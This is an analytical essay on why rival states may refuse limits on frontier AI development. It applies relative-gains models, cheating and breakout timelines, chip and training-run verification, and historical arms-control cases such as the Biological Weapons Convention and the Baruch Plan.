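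Snidal's result may also fail for public goods, which benefit every state whether or not it contributed to them. A research proposal listed on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded projects, argues that his model covers only cooperation between two states at a time and that his conclusions are wrong for public goods among many. A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose a state gives up 1 unit to make every state, including itself, 3 units better off. It gains 2 and every other state gains 3, so it values the measure at 2 − 3r and refuses if r is above two thirds. The number of other states makes no difference, because each of them gains 1 unit more than the state that acts. A country that made the whole world safer by restraining its AI industry while others did not restrain theirs would be in this position. If every state gave up 1 unit for the same benefit, they would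 all gain equally and the objection would disappear.

### Gains that accumulate

These models mostly treat a gap in gains as fixed in size. The political scientist John Matthews argued in 1996 that states should worry most about gaps that accumulate, because a state that gains more today is better placed to gain more tomorrow. A country that sells more aircraft this year may learn to build them more cheaply and win next year's orders too, whereas getting a better price for a shipment of wheat will probably bring no such advantage.

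Suppose an agreement gives A 1 unit more than B every year for ten years. If half of any lead disappears each year, A is never more than 2 units ahead. If the lead persists, A is 10 units ahead at the end. If it grows by 20% a year, A finishes about 26 units ahead. B could reasonably sign in the first case and refuse in the last, although the yearly terms are identical.

A gap that accumulates is not necessarily dangerous, because B may see the lead growing and leave the agreement after two years, when A is only 2.2 units ahead. Leaving protects B if A cannot do much harm with such a small lead and the lead stops growing, but not if A can keep building on what it has already learned. Matthews's argument therefore applies most to gains that a state cannot reverse by ending its cooperation.

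### Paying for security

B might also protect itself by signing the limit and spending part of its gain on defense. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 5. In the first version of the example, A would attack, because its 70% chance of winning makes an attack worth 23. But if B spends 2 of the 3 units it gains from the agreement on defenses that reduce A's chance to 60%, an attack is worth 0.6 × 40 − 5 = 19, and A stays at peace. B ends up with 1 + 20 = 21, which is still better than refusing, so the agreement survives.

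This spending is one of the costs of anarchy, since B would not need to spend anything on defense if someone else could protect it. Powell examined the choice between arms and consumption in a 1993 article, *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, and economists have since built similar choices into models of trade between rivals. A full model would let A arm too. If A answered B's defenses with 2 units of its own and restored its 70% chance of winning, B would have wasted its money and done better to refuse the limit.

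Powell's 2006 article describes a further mechanism, in which the cost of defense can become a reason for war. A state compares the cost of deterring an attack with the expected cost of eliminating the threat. Suppose B has to spend 1 unit every year to deter A, and weights each year's spending at 0.9 times the year before. Deterrence then costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, so B may be tempted by a war that would remove the threat for good at an expected cost of 8. An agreement that made deterrence cheaper could therefore be worth a great deal to B, even if A gained more from it in other ways.

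### Conditions under which relative gains should matter

No single condition is enough. For example, a gap that would decide a war matters little if the war would cost the winner more than it could gain. Taken together, the models suggest that relative gains should block more agreements, on AI or anything else, when:

- war or coercion is a real possibility, because fighting costs little compared with what the winner would get;
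- the gap in gains is large enough to change who would win;
- two states are much stronger than the rest, or a state fears one rival far more than any other;
- gaps tend to grow over time and do not fade;
- the state that falls behind cannot catch up, arm itself or find allies before its partner can use the lead;
- the partner cannot credibly commit itself not to use the lead;
- each side would already gain by breaking the agreement while the other kept it.

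## Features of advanced AI that make relative gains matter more

Frontier AI already meets some of these conditions. Whether it meets the rest depends on whether certain forecasts are right. The most disputed forecast is that a lead in AI could let one state disarm a nuclear rival.

### Gains that convert into power

Grieco expected a state to worry more about its partner's gains when those gains convert easily into capabilities and carry over into other fields. Most civilian technology takes work to convert. A car factory needs new tools and many months before it can produce tanks. But a model that is better at writing software is usually also better at breaking into it, so a company that trains one for ordinary customers has made something its country's spies can use.

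The evidence is strongest for cyber operations. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released earlier in 2026, could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. By August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a newer model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, and it moved work on Astra into more secure research environments, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

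A government that gets such a model some months before its rival does could use it to read the rival's messages in peacetime or shut down its power stations in a war. The advantage fades once the rival has a similar model and uses it to repair its software, although the rival cannot take back secrets it has already lost.

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. AI might also make weapons cheaper to design and build. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that aerospace manufacturing depends heavily on office work. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration, sales and legal work take another 21% to 22%. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts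 may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for engineering and testing. If AI did most of that work, missiles and satellites would become much cheaper. Pimpale concedes that AI is far less mature in mechanical and electrical engineering than in software, so these savings are still a forecast.

A limit on AI can affect both sides equally even when civilian AI is easy to convert to military use. If A and B both stop training larger systems, neither gets the military benefits of those systems. B would then worry about what the limit still allowed, such as A's progress in chipmaking or in using existing models in its army. A limit on military uses alone would reassure B less, because A could keep improving the same models for business.

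### AI that speeds up AI research

John Matthews's warning about gaps that accumulate may apply especially strongly to AI, because AI can do some of the research that improves it. Researchers think of an improvement, write code to test it, run experiments and build the successful ideas into the next model. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, can speed up several of these steps. The next model then arrives sooner and is a better agent, which speeds up work on the model after that. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

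Suppose B is six months ahead of A. The first new generation of AI takes each 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth. By the time A finishes its sixth generation, B has finished its eighth. B is still only six months ahead, but six months is now enough time to develop about two generations instead of half of one. If progress becomes harder as fast as the agents improve, every generation takes 12 months and B's lead stays at half a generation.

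The same example shows why a leader might resist a limit. If A and B both stopped now for three years, B would still lead by half a generation at the end. Without the limit, B's lead would grow to about 1.3 generations in that time, which is why A would like the limit.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, it estimated that its agents had completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents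 succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices.

These numbers do not measure how much faster OpenAI's research is going. The company cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and the work that agents cannot do will take up a growing share of researchers' time. A shortage of computing power could also slow research.

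Better evidence of an actual speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and that the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further.

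The study was not a controlled experiment, and well-defined tasks may be the ones where AI helps most. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers," so the company was evidently concerned about relative gains itself.

None of this shows that one country is widening its lead over another, because A's researchers can use agents too. If both countries speed up equally, the lead stays the same in months, but each month represents more progress. But agents run on chips, so a country that is short of chips will also be short of automated researchers, however many engineers it trains.

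### Few rivals at the frontier

In Snidal's model, a state cares much less about its partner's gain when there are even one or two more comparable powers. Very few states are comparable powers in frontier AI, because training the best systems takes enormous computing power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think only well-resourced states could develop superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They name the United States, working with its allies, and perhaps China.

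Most other countries are likely to matter as suppliers or allies of these two. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies. The players typically formed national blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. A state's ally does not distract it from its main rival the way another independent rival would, so two blocs resemble Snidal's two-state case.

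Having few rivals can also help cooperation, because A and B would have less reason to fear that a third state would overtake them both while they observed a limit. That makes the limit more useful to both, but B would still care just as much about how its gains compared with A's.

### Could a lead defeat a nuclear deterrent?

All this may matter less than it seems between nuclear-armed states. In the earlier example, A attacked B only if war would do A little harm, but the harm from nuclear retaliation would outweigh anything A could gain. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and nuclear deterrence with Nikita Lalwani, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that as long as deterrence holds, even a large lead in AI will not necessarily let one state dominate another. For example, the United States is about 15 times richer than Russia but still has to be careful with it.

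This protection depends on mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. The argument that AI could end it has roughly five steps:

1. One state automates AI research before its rival, and a small lead becomes a large one.
2. It puts its AI systems to work on military engineering, and the cost of developing and building weapons falls about tenfold. Pimpale thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s.
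3. It builds satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors in numbers its rival cannot match.
4. It becomes able to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons in one attack and to shoot down the missiles that survive.
5. The rival has to give in to its threats, even if no attack ever takes place.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), links the research loop to military power in this way. A contributor to West Point's Modern War Institute also considers a shortcut, in which superintelligence invents a "wonder weapon" that disables the enemy's command systems and overwhelms everything else it has. Nobody can check whether such a weapon is possible, whereas claims about the slower route concern physical objects that people can examine.

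Submarines are probably the hardest to deal with. In some conditions, satellite radar can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine, and in clear weather lasers can detect even a stationary one at depths of up to about 200 meters. Pimpale thinks that large constellations of radar and laser satellites could expose submarines, and that underwater drones could then follow them. But one submarine can carry enough warheads to devastate a country, so the attacker has to find them all at the same time. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the searches are independent. For a 99% chance of finding all ten, it would need about 99.9% for each. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* emphasizes that the ocean is also vast and noisy.

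China and Russia also have missiles on mobile launchers, which they can disperse in a crisis. The launchers are easy to destroy once found, and the radar satellites that search for submarines could look for them too. AI could help by recognizing the launchers in satellite images. The defender could respond with decoys, camouflage and tunnels, move the launchers at night, or attack the satellites. Some of these measures are cheap compared with a constellation of satellites.

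The attacker knows where the missile silos are but has to hit them before the missiles launch. A submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometers in about 10 minutes. Cyberattacks might confuse the defender's warning systems, though even Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack them outright. Nuclear missiles can also work with 1950s technology, as an essay in Lawfare points out, which limits how far better software alone could defeat them.

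Missile defense would have to stop whatever was left. The defender has usually been at a disadvantage because an interceptor costs much more than a missile. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender could afford to keep up.

Even then, the defense would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose 50 warheads survive the first strike and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target. With one interceptor per warhead, about five warheads get through. With two per warhead, and if failures are independent, each warhead has a 1% chance of getting through, but the chance of stopping all 50 is still only about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). Interceptors in orbit would also have to far outnumber the warheads, because most of them would be over the wrong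 part of the Earth at any given moment. Pimpale envisions tens of thousands of interceptors.

Leaders might also refuse to order an attack that would kill millions of people. Pimpale expects more accurate missiles to weaken this restraint, because they could destroy silos with much smaller warheads and little fallout. He puts the possible death toll in the tens of thousands. An attacker would have to trust that estimate and that it had not missed any of the rival's weapons.

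The argument also depends on speed. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI improves military power gradually, rivals can keep up, and if they see a decisive advantage coming, they can attack or sabotage the project first. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology has so far changed slowly enough for states to protect their nuclear forces in time, and that automated research could leap years or decades ahead. But the attacker would still have to manufacture the satellites and interceptors and put them into orbit, so its AI lead would have to last until they were in place. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation only in 2028. A rival could watch the construction and build more missiles in response, although at Pimpale's prices it would eventually lose that contest.

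### Doubts that a lead would last

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues instead that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, shifts the balance of power toward the country that spreads it best through its whole economy. That country need not have invented the technology or have the leading companies in it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States rose to economic leadership by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. Japan later led in parts of electronics and chipmaking but never overtook the United States, which adopted computers more widely. Ding gives much of the credit to education systems that train large numbers of ordinary engineers.

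Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to war in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their main case. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect armies broadly, but only after a long delay, and to favor countries with a strong industrial base in that technology.

If they are right, a three-year limit on training larger systems would barely change the balance of power, because A and B could both spend those years spreading the use of the systems they already have. Relative gains would still matter, since one state might do this better. But the gap would open slowly, and the lagging state could copy what worked. The main doubt about applying Ding's history to AI is that machine tools and electricity could not do an engineer's work. AI that can do that work would relieve the shortage of skills that held other countries back, though factories and armies would still need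 new equipment and new ways of working.

Followers have also caught up quickly in AI itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download and run, said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models at release, according to Transformer. Brundage and Werner (2025) conclude in *America First Meets Safety First* that China will inevitably have very powerful AI, even if it does not equal America's. They point out that ten times as much computing power gives much less than ten times the performance. Export controls on chips have slowed China, but Brundage and Werner think the controls have also pushed its researchers to use chips more efficiently.

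Comparisons of released models can make the followers look closer than they are, because companies keep stronger models for their own use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when one counts these internal models. A six-month lag also represents more progress than it used to. At 1.9 times the old pace, it equals about 11 months of earlier progress.

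In the Intelligence Rising games, several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, so no single winner emerged. Theft helps explain how rivals could stay close, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues list stolen models and research secrets among the most common events in the games. These results depend partly on the designers' rules. Losing teams also often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, which suggests that players took the possibility of a decisive lead seriously even when the race was close.

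### Present evidence and disputed forecasts

AI's usefulness in cyber operations and the small number of states at the frontier are enough to make states more sensitive to relative gains today. The effect of the research loop is less certain. AI is probably speeding up research at leading companies, but this makes the gap between states more dangerous only if the follower speeds up less or the acceleration continues for some years. The threat to nuclear deterrence is a forecast, and it requires a long-lasting lead and success against submarines, mobile missiles and every surviving warhead.

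A government can refuse a limit because of this forecast even if it thinks the forecast is probably wrong. In the earlier example, the limit is worth 3 to B and peace with A is worth 20. Suppose a decisive lead would let A take the whole 20. B loses from the limit if the limit raises A's chance of such a lead by more than 15 percentage points, since 0.15 × 20 = 3. If the limit lowers A's chance, the same fear gives B a reason to sign.

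B may also hope for a decisive lead of its own. Pimpale expects the leading state to refuse a treaty from which only its rival would gain. If B has a 30% chance of a decisive lead that would let it take A's 20, a limit that removed this chance would take away an expected 6 from B, twice what B otherwise gains from the limit. B would then sign only if it thought A's chance of a decisive lead, which the limit would also remove, was at least 15%.

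## Fear of cheating on limits to AI development

Suppose A and B agree on a version of the three-year limit that is worth exactly 3 to each of them. B no longer has to worry that the terms favor A, but it still has to worry that A will break the limit while B keeps it. JD Vance, the US vice president, raised this concern when an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*.

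### What the fear depends on

The danger to B depends on what A would gain by cheating, how likely B is to detect it, how long detection takes, and how long B then needs to respond. The last three determine q, the chance that B catches A in time.

Suppose that a successful breakout lets A take the 20 units that B would otherwise enjoy from peace. If B catches A in time, which happens with probability q, the limit collapses and neither side gains anything from it. Cheating is worth 20(1 − q) to A on average, and keeping the limit is worth 3, so A does at least as well by keeping it if q is 85% or more. If a successful breakout were worth only 4, a q of 25% would be enough. With the breakout still worth 20, a penalty of 5 units for getting caught, perhaps through lost access to chips, would lower the required q from 85% to 68%.

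B may need more reassurance than this, because A's leaders could be reckless or overconfident about their ability to hide cheating. If p is the chance that A cheats anyway, and q is 85%, B's expected gain from the limit is 3(1 − p) − 0.15 × 20p = 3 − 6p, so B should sign only if p is below 50%. If q is 50%, p has to be below about 23%.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause frontier AI development and also finds that monitoring can deter cheating without reliably stopping it. With Gan's payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

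### A dated example

One side is safe if the time it takes to detect the other's secret program and respond is shorter than the other's breakout time. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes more than six months because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

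After both countries have paused for 12 months, the follower would need only 8.61 months to catch up, and after 24 months only 5.74. Neither country's models improve during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips, so a secret program that starts later has more computing power from its first day.

Suppose the limit between A and B starts on January 1, 2028. B needs four months to detect a secret program and two more to restart its own training.

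| A starts cheating | B detects it | B has responded | A catches up | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2028 | July 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 | six months to spare |
| January 1, 2029 | May 1, 2029 | July 1, 2029 | about September 19, 2029 | 11 weeks to spare |
| January 1, 2030 | May 1, 2030 | July 1, 2030 | about June 23, 2030 | a week too late |

Inspections that protect B in the first two years fail in the third. If A waits until September 2030 to cheat, however, it will gain much less, because the limit will expire before it can catch up. The margins also depend on how far behind A is. If A had as much computing power as B and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and B's response would come too late even if A cheated on the first day of the limit.

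These numbers are illustrative and rest on the assumption that overtaking B's frozen models is enough to win. In Gan's example, a leader that pauses for a full 36 months still reaches the most advanced level first, because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from. The shrinking window therefore matters only if A can do serious harm with a temporary lead, for example by disabling B's data centers.

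B must also be willing to respond. If its leaders think an open race would probably end in catastrophe, they may prefer to keep pausing even after they catch A cheating, and A may count on this. Politics can also delay a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank, published a paper arguing that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the arms control process.

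### Why states refuse inspections

More thorough inspections would help B catch A in time, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even an honest A often has reason to refuse them. Inspectors who confirm that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would choose to exploit what it learns. If deterring cheating takes more transparency than the inspected state can safely allow, the two states cannot agree, even though both would save money by not arming.

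The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating is higher when a state could arm quickly and would gain a lot by doing so. But Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing of military value besides whether a state was complying. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would do no better than a state that armed openly. Monitoring would not have to be perfect, because each state also gains from keeping the agreement.

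The first case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both concealed the weapons programs and protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Giving inspectors the access needed to reassure the United States about the weapons programs would therefore also have shown it how to reach him.

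Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction. The powers failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in Cold War negotiations. They calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

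The Iraqi case has another possible explanation, since a US government that wanted Saddam gone might have refused a deal anyway. The interwar case is stronger evidence because the same governments, negotiating in the same years, reached agreement only on weapons they could watch from outside.

Inspectors in A's data centers might learn its training methods, what its army uses AI for, and where sabotage would do the most damage. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that this would change little, because states can already steal such secrets by bribing employees and hacking companies. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and computing records.

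This proposal needs no new technology. But stealing secrets takes time and sometimes fails, and Anthropic thought its secrets valuable enough to justify redacting much of METR's evidence. A neutral inspector that reported only violations would expose less. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that an AI system could review a company's code in this way. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system.

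### Military use, civilian use and the "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why inspections are more dangerous for some technologies than for others. They use two dimensions:

- **Distinguishability** is how easy it is to tell military uses from civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors need more access.
- **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors are more likely to learn about other things.

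Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology is isolated enough from the rest of the economy that inspectors learn little about anything else. Warships are highly integrated but easy to tell from merchant ships. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail in what they call the "dead zone," where technologies are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

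The study examined 24 technologies and found five cases in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, which had serious verification problems. The superpowers tried three times to restrict anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Five cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and anyone who rates these technologies today already knows which negotiations failed, which could bias the ratings.

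Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too. They suggest that states concentrate on limiting what they do with AI and not which systems they have, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage. Their prediction treats AI as a single technology. Its components differ, and a rough application of the two dimensions might look like this:

| Component | Can inspectors tell military from civilian use? | Integration | Consequence for a limit |
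|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | no, the same chips do both | high | few companies make them, so inspectors can count new ones |
| Large data centers | not from outside, though the buildings are easy to see | high | inspectors may see other customers' secrets |
| Large training runs | only with access to code and data | moderate, since few organizations carry them out | most like nuclear technology |
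| Algorithms | rarely | high | small experiments leave few traces |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | no, the same file can do both | high | anyone with access can copy them |

Training runs are probably the best target for a limit. If the limit covers every run above a certain size, inspectors do not have to decide whether a run is military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have made motorized armies easy to detect by banning all motorized vehicles. That ban would have cost their economies a great deal, and a limit on all large training runs would also give up civilian benefits to make violations easier to detect.

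### What inspectors could verify

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and they think the first two are technically feasible. Inspectors could watch declared data centers with cameras and power meters, and cut the power if still in doubt. New chips are easy to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them.

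Chips hidden in small groups are much harder to detect than large data centers. Researchers usually measure computing power in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Satellites can reliably find data centers with about 10,000 H100s or more, which use around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. But 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

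Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips have no traceable owner. They cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is actively concealing its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centers, or training spread over many small sites.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow no more than 16 H100 chips together outside monitored facilities and prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would exceed the training limit in about three days.

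Leading models already use far more computing power than such a low limit allows, so breaking it is not yet a breakout. Two of the other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. The same site would take almost eight years to reach that, but a site with 100,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months.

Research on algorithms is even harder to police. Scher lists 28 possible methods for doing so, including whistleblower rewards, interviews and search warrants, but also cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Nobody could reliably find every cluster of that size. But some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger cluster to test them.

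A secret project would also need researchers. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI, few enough to monitor, and any of them who knew about the project might reveal it. These safeguards against cheating will weaken as AI systems do more of the research.

Most of this work concerns detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars on cheating but does not cover enforcement, and Koopmanschap and Barten also stop at detection. In the example with dates, these proposals would help B shorten the four months it takes to detect cheating but not the two months it takes to respond.

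### Leaving the agreement openly

A state can also escape a limit legally, by withdrawing from the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that earlier arms control and environmental treaties rarely define when their purpose has been achieved. They mostly cover what happens if a member wants to leave before then.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is short because a country outside the agreement might start building a data center large enough to challenge the members, and the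 fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months.

Open withdrawal is less dangerous to B than secret cheating. If A gave four months' notice on January 1, 2030, B would learn of A's plans immediately. B could be ready to restart training by March 1, two months before A could legally resume. A could still prepare before giving notice by buying chips and designing its next model, so inspectors would have to watch for preparations as well as violations.

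### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the strongest counterexample to the hope that rivals will keep an agreement they cannot verify. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention. The Soviet government then expanded its own biological weapons program, much of it under Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, and much of the same equipment can be used to make vaccines and weapons.

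In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the country had violated it.

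The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention even though its main rival was complying, and a deadly accident was not enough to expose it. The convention had no inspections, so this case does not show that inspections fail. The violation did not ruin the United States, whose nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. The convention survived and now has 189 members, which is consistent with an argument in War on the Rocks that people often misunderstand the effects of treaty violations.

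If an AI breakout could overcome a nuclear deterrent, being wrong about the other side's compliance for even one year, let alone 17, could endanger B. But cheating should be easier to detect, because large AI projects need far more specialized equipment and electricity than a biological weapons laboratory.

### Catching cheating in time

Supporters of a limit can reply that B can miss some violations as long as it catches A before A gets too far ahead to stop. B could tolerate a small hidden cluster, for example, if A would need years to build anything dangerous with it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable enough, and the consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

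Realists can accept this standard but doubt that B can meet it for long. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so the breakout time shrinks even if nobody installs another chip. Suppose that in January 2028 a decisive capability takes 10²⁷ operations, and the requirement halves every year. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would need nine and a half months if it started then, less than five if it started in January 2029, and less than two and a half if it started in January 2030. B's six months would be enough only in the first case.

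Inspectors would also have to find smaller sites each year, because by 2030 a site with 25,000 H100s could do what had required 100,000 two years earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail. Restrictions on research could slow the decline in the computing power A needs, but they are among the hardest to verify.

B can respond faster if it keeps its own data centers and staff ready to restart. The two states could also limit chip production, which would slow the growth in computing power that shortens A's breakout time. In Gan's example, for the first 18.9 months, the benefits of cooperation justify the cost of monitoring. If both countries also have to do the same safety research, the agreement becomes more valuable, and this period grows to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.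 A one-year limit is therefore much easier to defend against this objection than the five years Finke recommends, unless inspections improve about as quickly as the algorithms.

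## Why the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons

Between 1963 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements to limit nuclear weapons, although each feared that the other might attack. These agreements are the main counterexample to the realist case, because no technology of the time mattered more to the balance of power. An earlier attempt to reach an agreement failed in 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb.

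### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a US government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could easily make material for bombs. Any such plant run by a national government would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what the government intended. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a modified version to a United Nations commission on June 14. His version also barred countries from using their Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement.

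The United States would hand over its knowledge, plants and nuclear material in stages, and its finished weapons last. But the authority had to begin with a survey of the world's uranium. Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser to the French delegation at the talks, points out in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that foreign staff would therefore have entered the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up their bombs. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the weapons be given up before inspections began.

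| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | uranium survey and international control | ban on nuclear weapons |
| Destruction of existing bombs | at a late stage, with no date | within three months of ratification |
| Who enforces the ban | an international authority with wide access | each government, under its own laws |
| What the other side feared | opening its territory while America still had bombs | disarming with no way to detect a Soviet bomb program |

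The United States was sending its wartime army home and relied on the bomb to offset the large Soviet forces in Europe. President Harry Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. The Soviet Union had no bomb, and it kept the locations of its factories and bases secret to protect them from an American atomic attack. Inspectors looking for uranium would have helped the Americans choose targets. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in later negotiations.

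The plan also divided the gains unequally. Even after destroying its last bomb, the United States would have had people who knew how to build another. The Acheson-Lilienthal report assured Americans that if the system broke down during the transition, their country would be ahead, because all the working plants were on its soil. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly.

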